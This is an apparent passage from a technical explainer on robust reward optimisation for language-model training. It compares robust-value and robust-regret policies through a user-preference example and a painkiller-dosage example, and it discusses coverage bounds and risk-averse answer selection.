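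The 70/30 example shows what happens when the error comes from how the fit combines disagreements. With unlimited comparisons, r̂ places A 0.10 above B, while users on average value B 0.20 more than A. Only the difference between A and B matters, so the error is 0.30, and a set with δ = 0.30 is just large enough to include r*. The robust-regret policy then gives A two-thirds of the time, for an average value of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the greedy policy. But because r̂ is at the center of the set, the policy never gives B more often than A, whatever the budget. At best it approaches an even split, worth 0.80, while always giving B would be worth 0.90.

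The robust-value policy reaches the even split as soon as δ exceeds 0.10. The even split ignores the ranking, which helps when the ranking is wrong and hurts when it is right.

A developer would also have little reason to choose δ = 0.30 here. Held-out comparisons and agreement within an ensemble would both suggest a budget near zero, so r* would lie outside the set and the policy would always give A. Neither the benchmark nor the earlier gold-model experiments could reveal this problem.

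### When is regret the right thing to limit?

Wang and colleagues argue for regret because a developer has to choose one policy before knowing the true reward, and regret measures how much value that choice loses compared with the best policy for that reward. A policy's worst value can be low because some plausible reward gives every policy a low value. Choosing a policy to guard against that reward can mean giving up large gains under all the others.

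They also compare the two rules when the set allows larger errors on responses that labellers rarely saw. For a single prompt, let μ_i be the share of response i in the training data, and require that

Σ_i μ_i·|s_i − r̂_i| ≤ ε.

For the painkiller answers, let μ be the reference policy. The learned reward is off by 4 on the confident answer, which has a 2 percent share under μ, so ε = 0.08 makes the set just large enough to include r*. The set allows only small errors on the vague and correct answers because they are so common, but it allows the confident answer any reward from −2 to 6. The robust-value policy gives the confident answer 5 percent of the time and the correct answer otherwise. The robust-regret policy gives the confident answer 62.5 percent of the time.

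| True value of the confident answer | Average reward, robust value | Average reward, robust regret |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.85 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 4.13 |

The robust-regret policy has a regret of about 1.9 whether the confident answer is harmful or excellent. The robust-value policy has a regret of 0.15 if the answer is harmful, but 4.75 if it is excellent. For film recommendations, someone might well prefer the robust-regret policy, because missing an excellent film is a real loss and a bad one does little harm. But few people would accept a drug-dosing policy that may poison most of its users on the chance that it will be unusually helpful instead.

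The general bounds show the same difference. The regret of robust value is at most 2ε times the largest ratio π*_i/μ_i, so it depends on how well the data cover the best policy, π*. Here π* always gives the correct answer, and the ratio is 1/0.38 ≈ 2.6. The bound for robust regret replaces π*_i with the difference between π*_i and π_i, where π is any policy that is best for some plausible reward. Wang and colleagues stress that this can be smaller, because probability that the two policies share cancels. It can also be much larger. In this example, the policy that always gives the wrong dose is best under r̂, and its ratio is 1/0.02 = 50.

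Differences among users are another reason to guard against low values. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among candidate answers with the same exponential formula as Hahami and colleagues, but apply it to the distribution of satisfaction across users and raters. An answer that leaves some people very dissatisfied scores below its average value. In the 70/30 example with c = 1, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.34, so the rule picks A even if the developer knows every user's values exactly. Zou and colleagues report that their method reduced disagreement and the risk of poor outcomes, while average quality stayed competitive.

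Zou and colleagues also give a statistical reason to penalize disagreement. If n people rate an answer, the uncertainty in its average rating is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings divided by √n, so the average is less certain for a controversial answer. This reason disappears as ratings accumulate. Protecting dissatisfied users remains a reason however many ratings there are, but it changes the target instead of correcting an error in r̂.

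For the painkiller question, a developer may not have to choose between the two rules. The robust-regret policy gives the confident answer so often only because the set allows that answer to be worth up to 6, six times as much as the correct answer. If the developer is sure that no dosage answer can be worth more than the correct one, and trusts the scores of the other two answers, both rules give the correct answer every time. The set is then no longer centered on r̂, because r̂ scores the confident answer at 2, above that limit. The developer has to get the limit from knowledge about medicines, because neither the comparisons nor the spread of an ensemble provides it.
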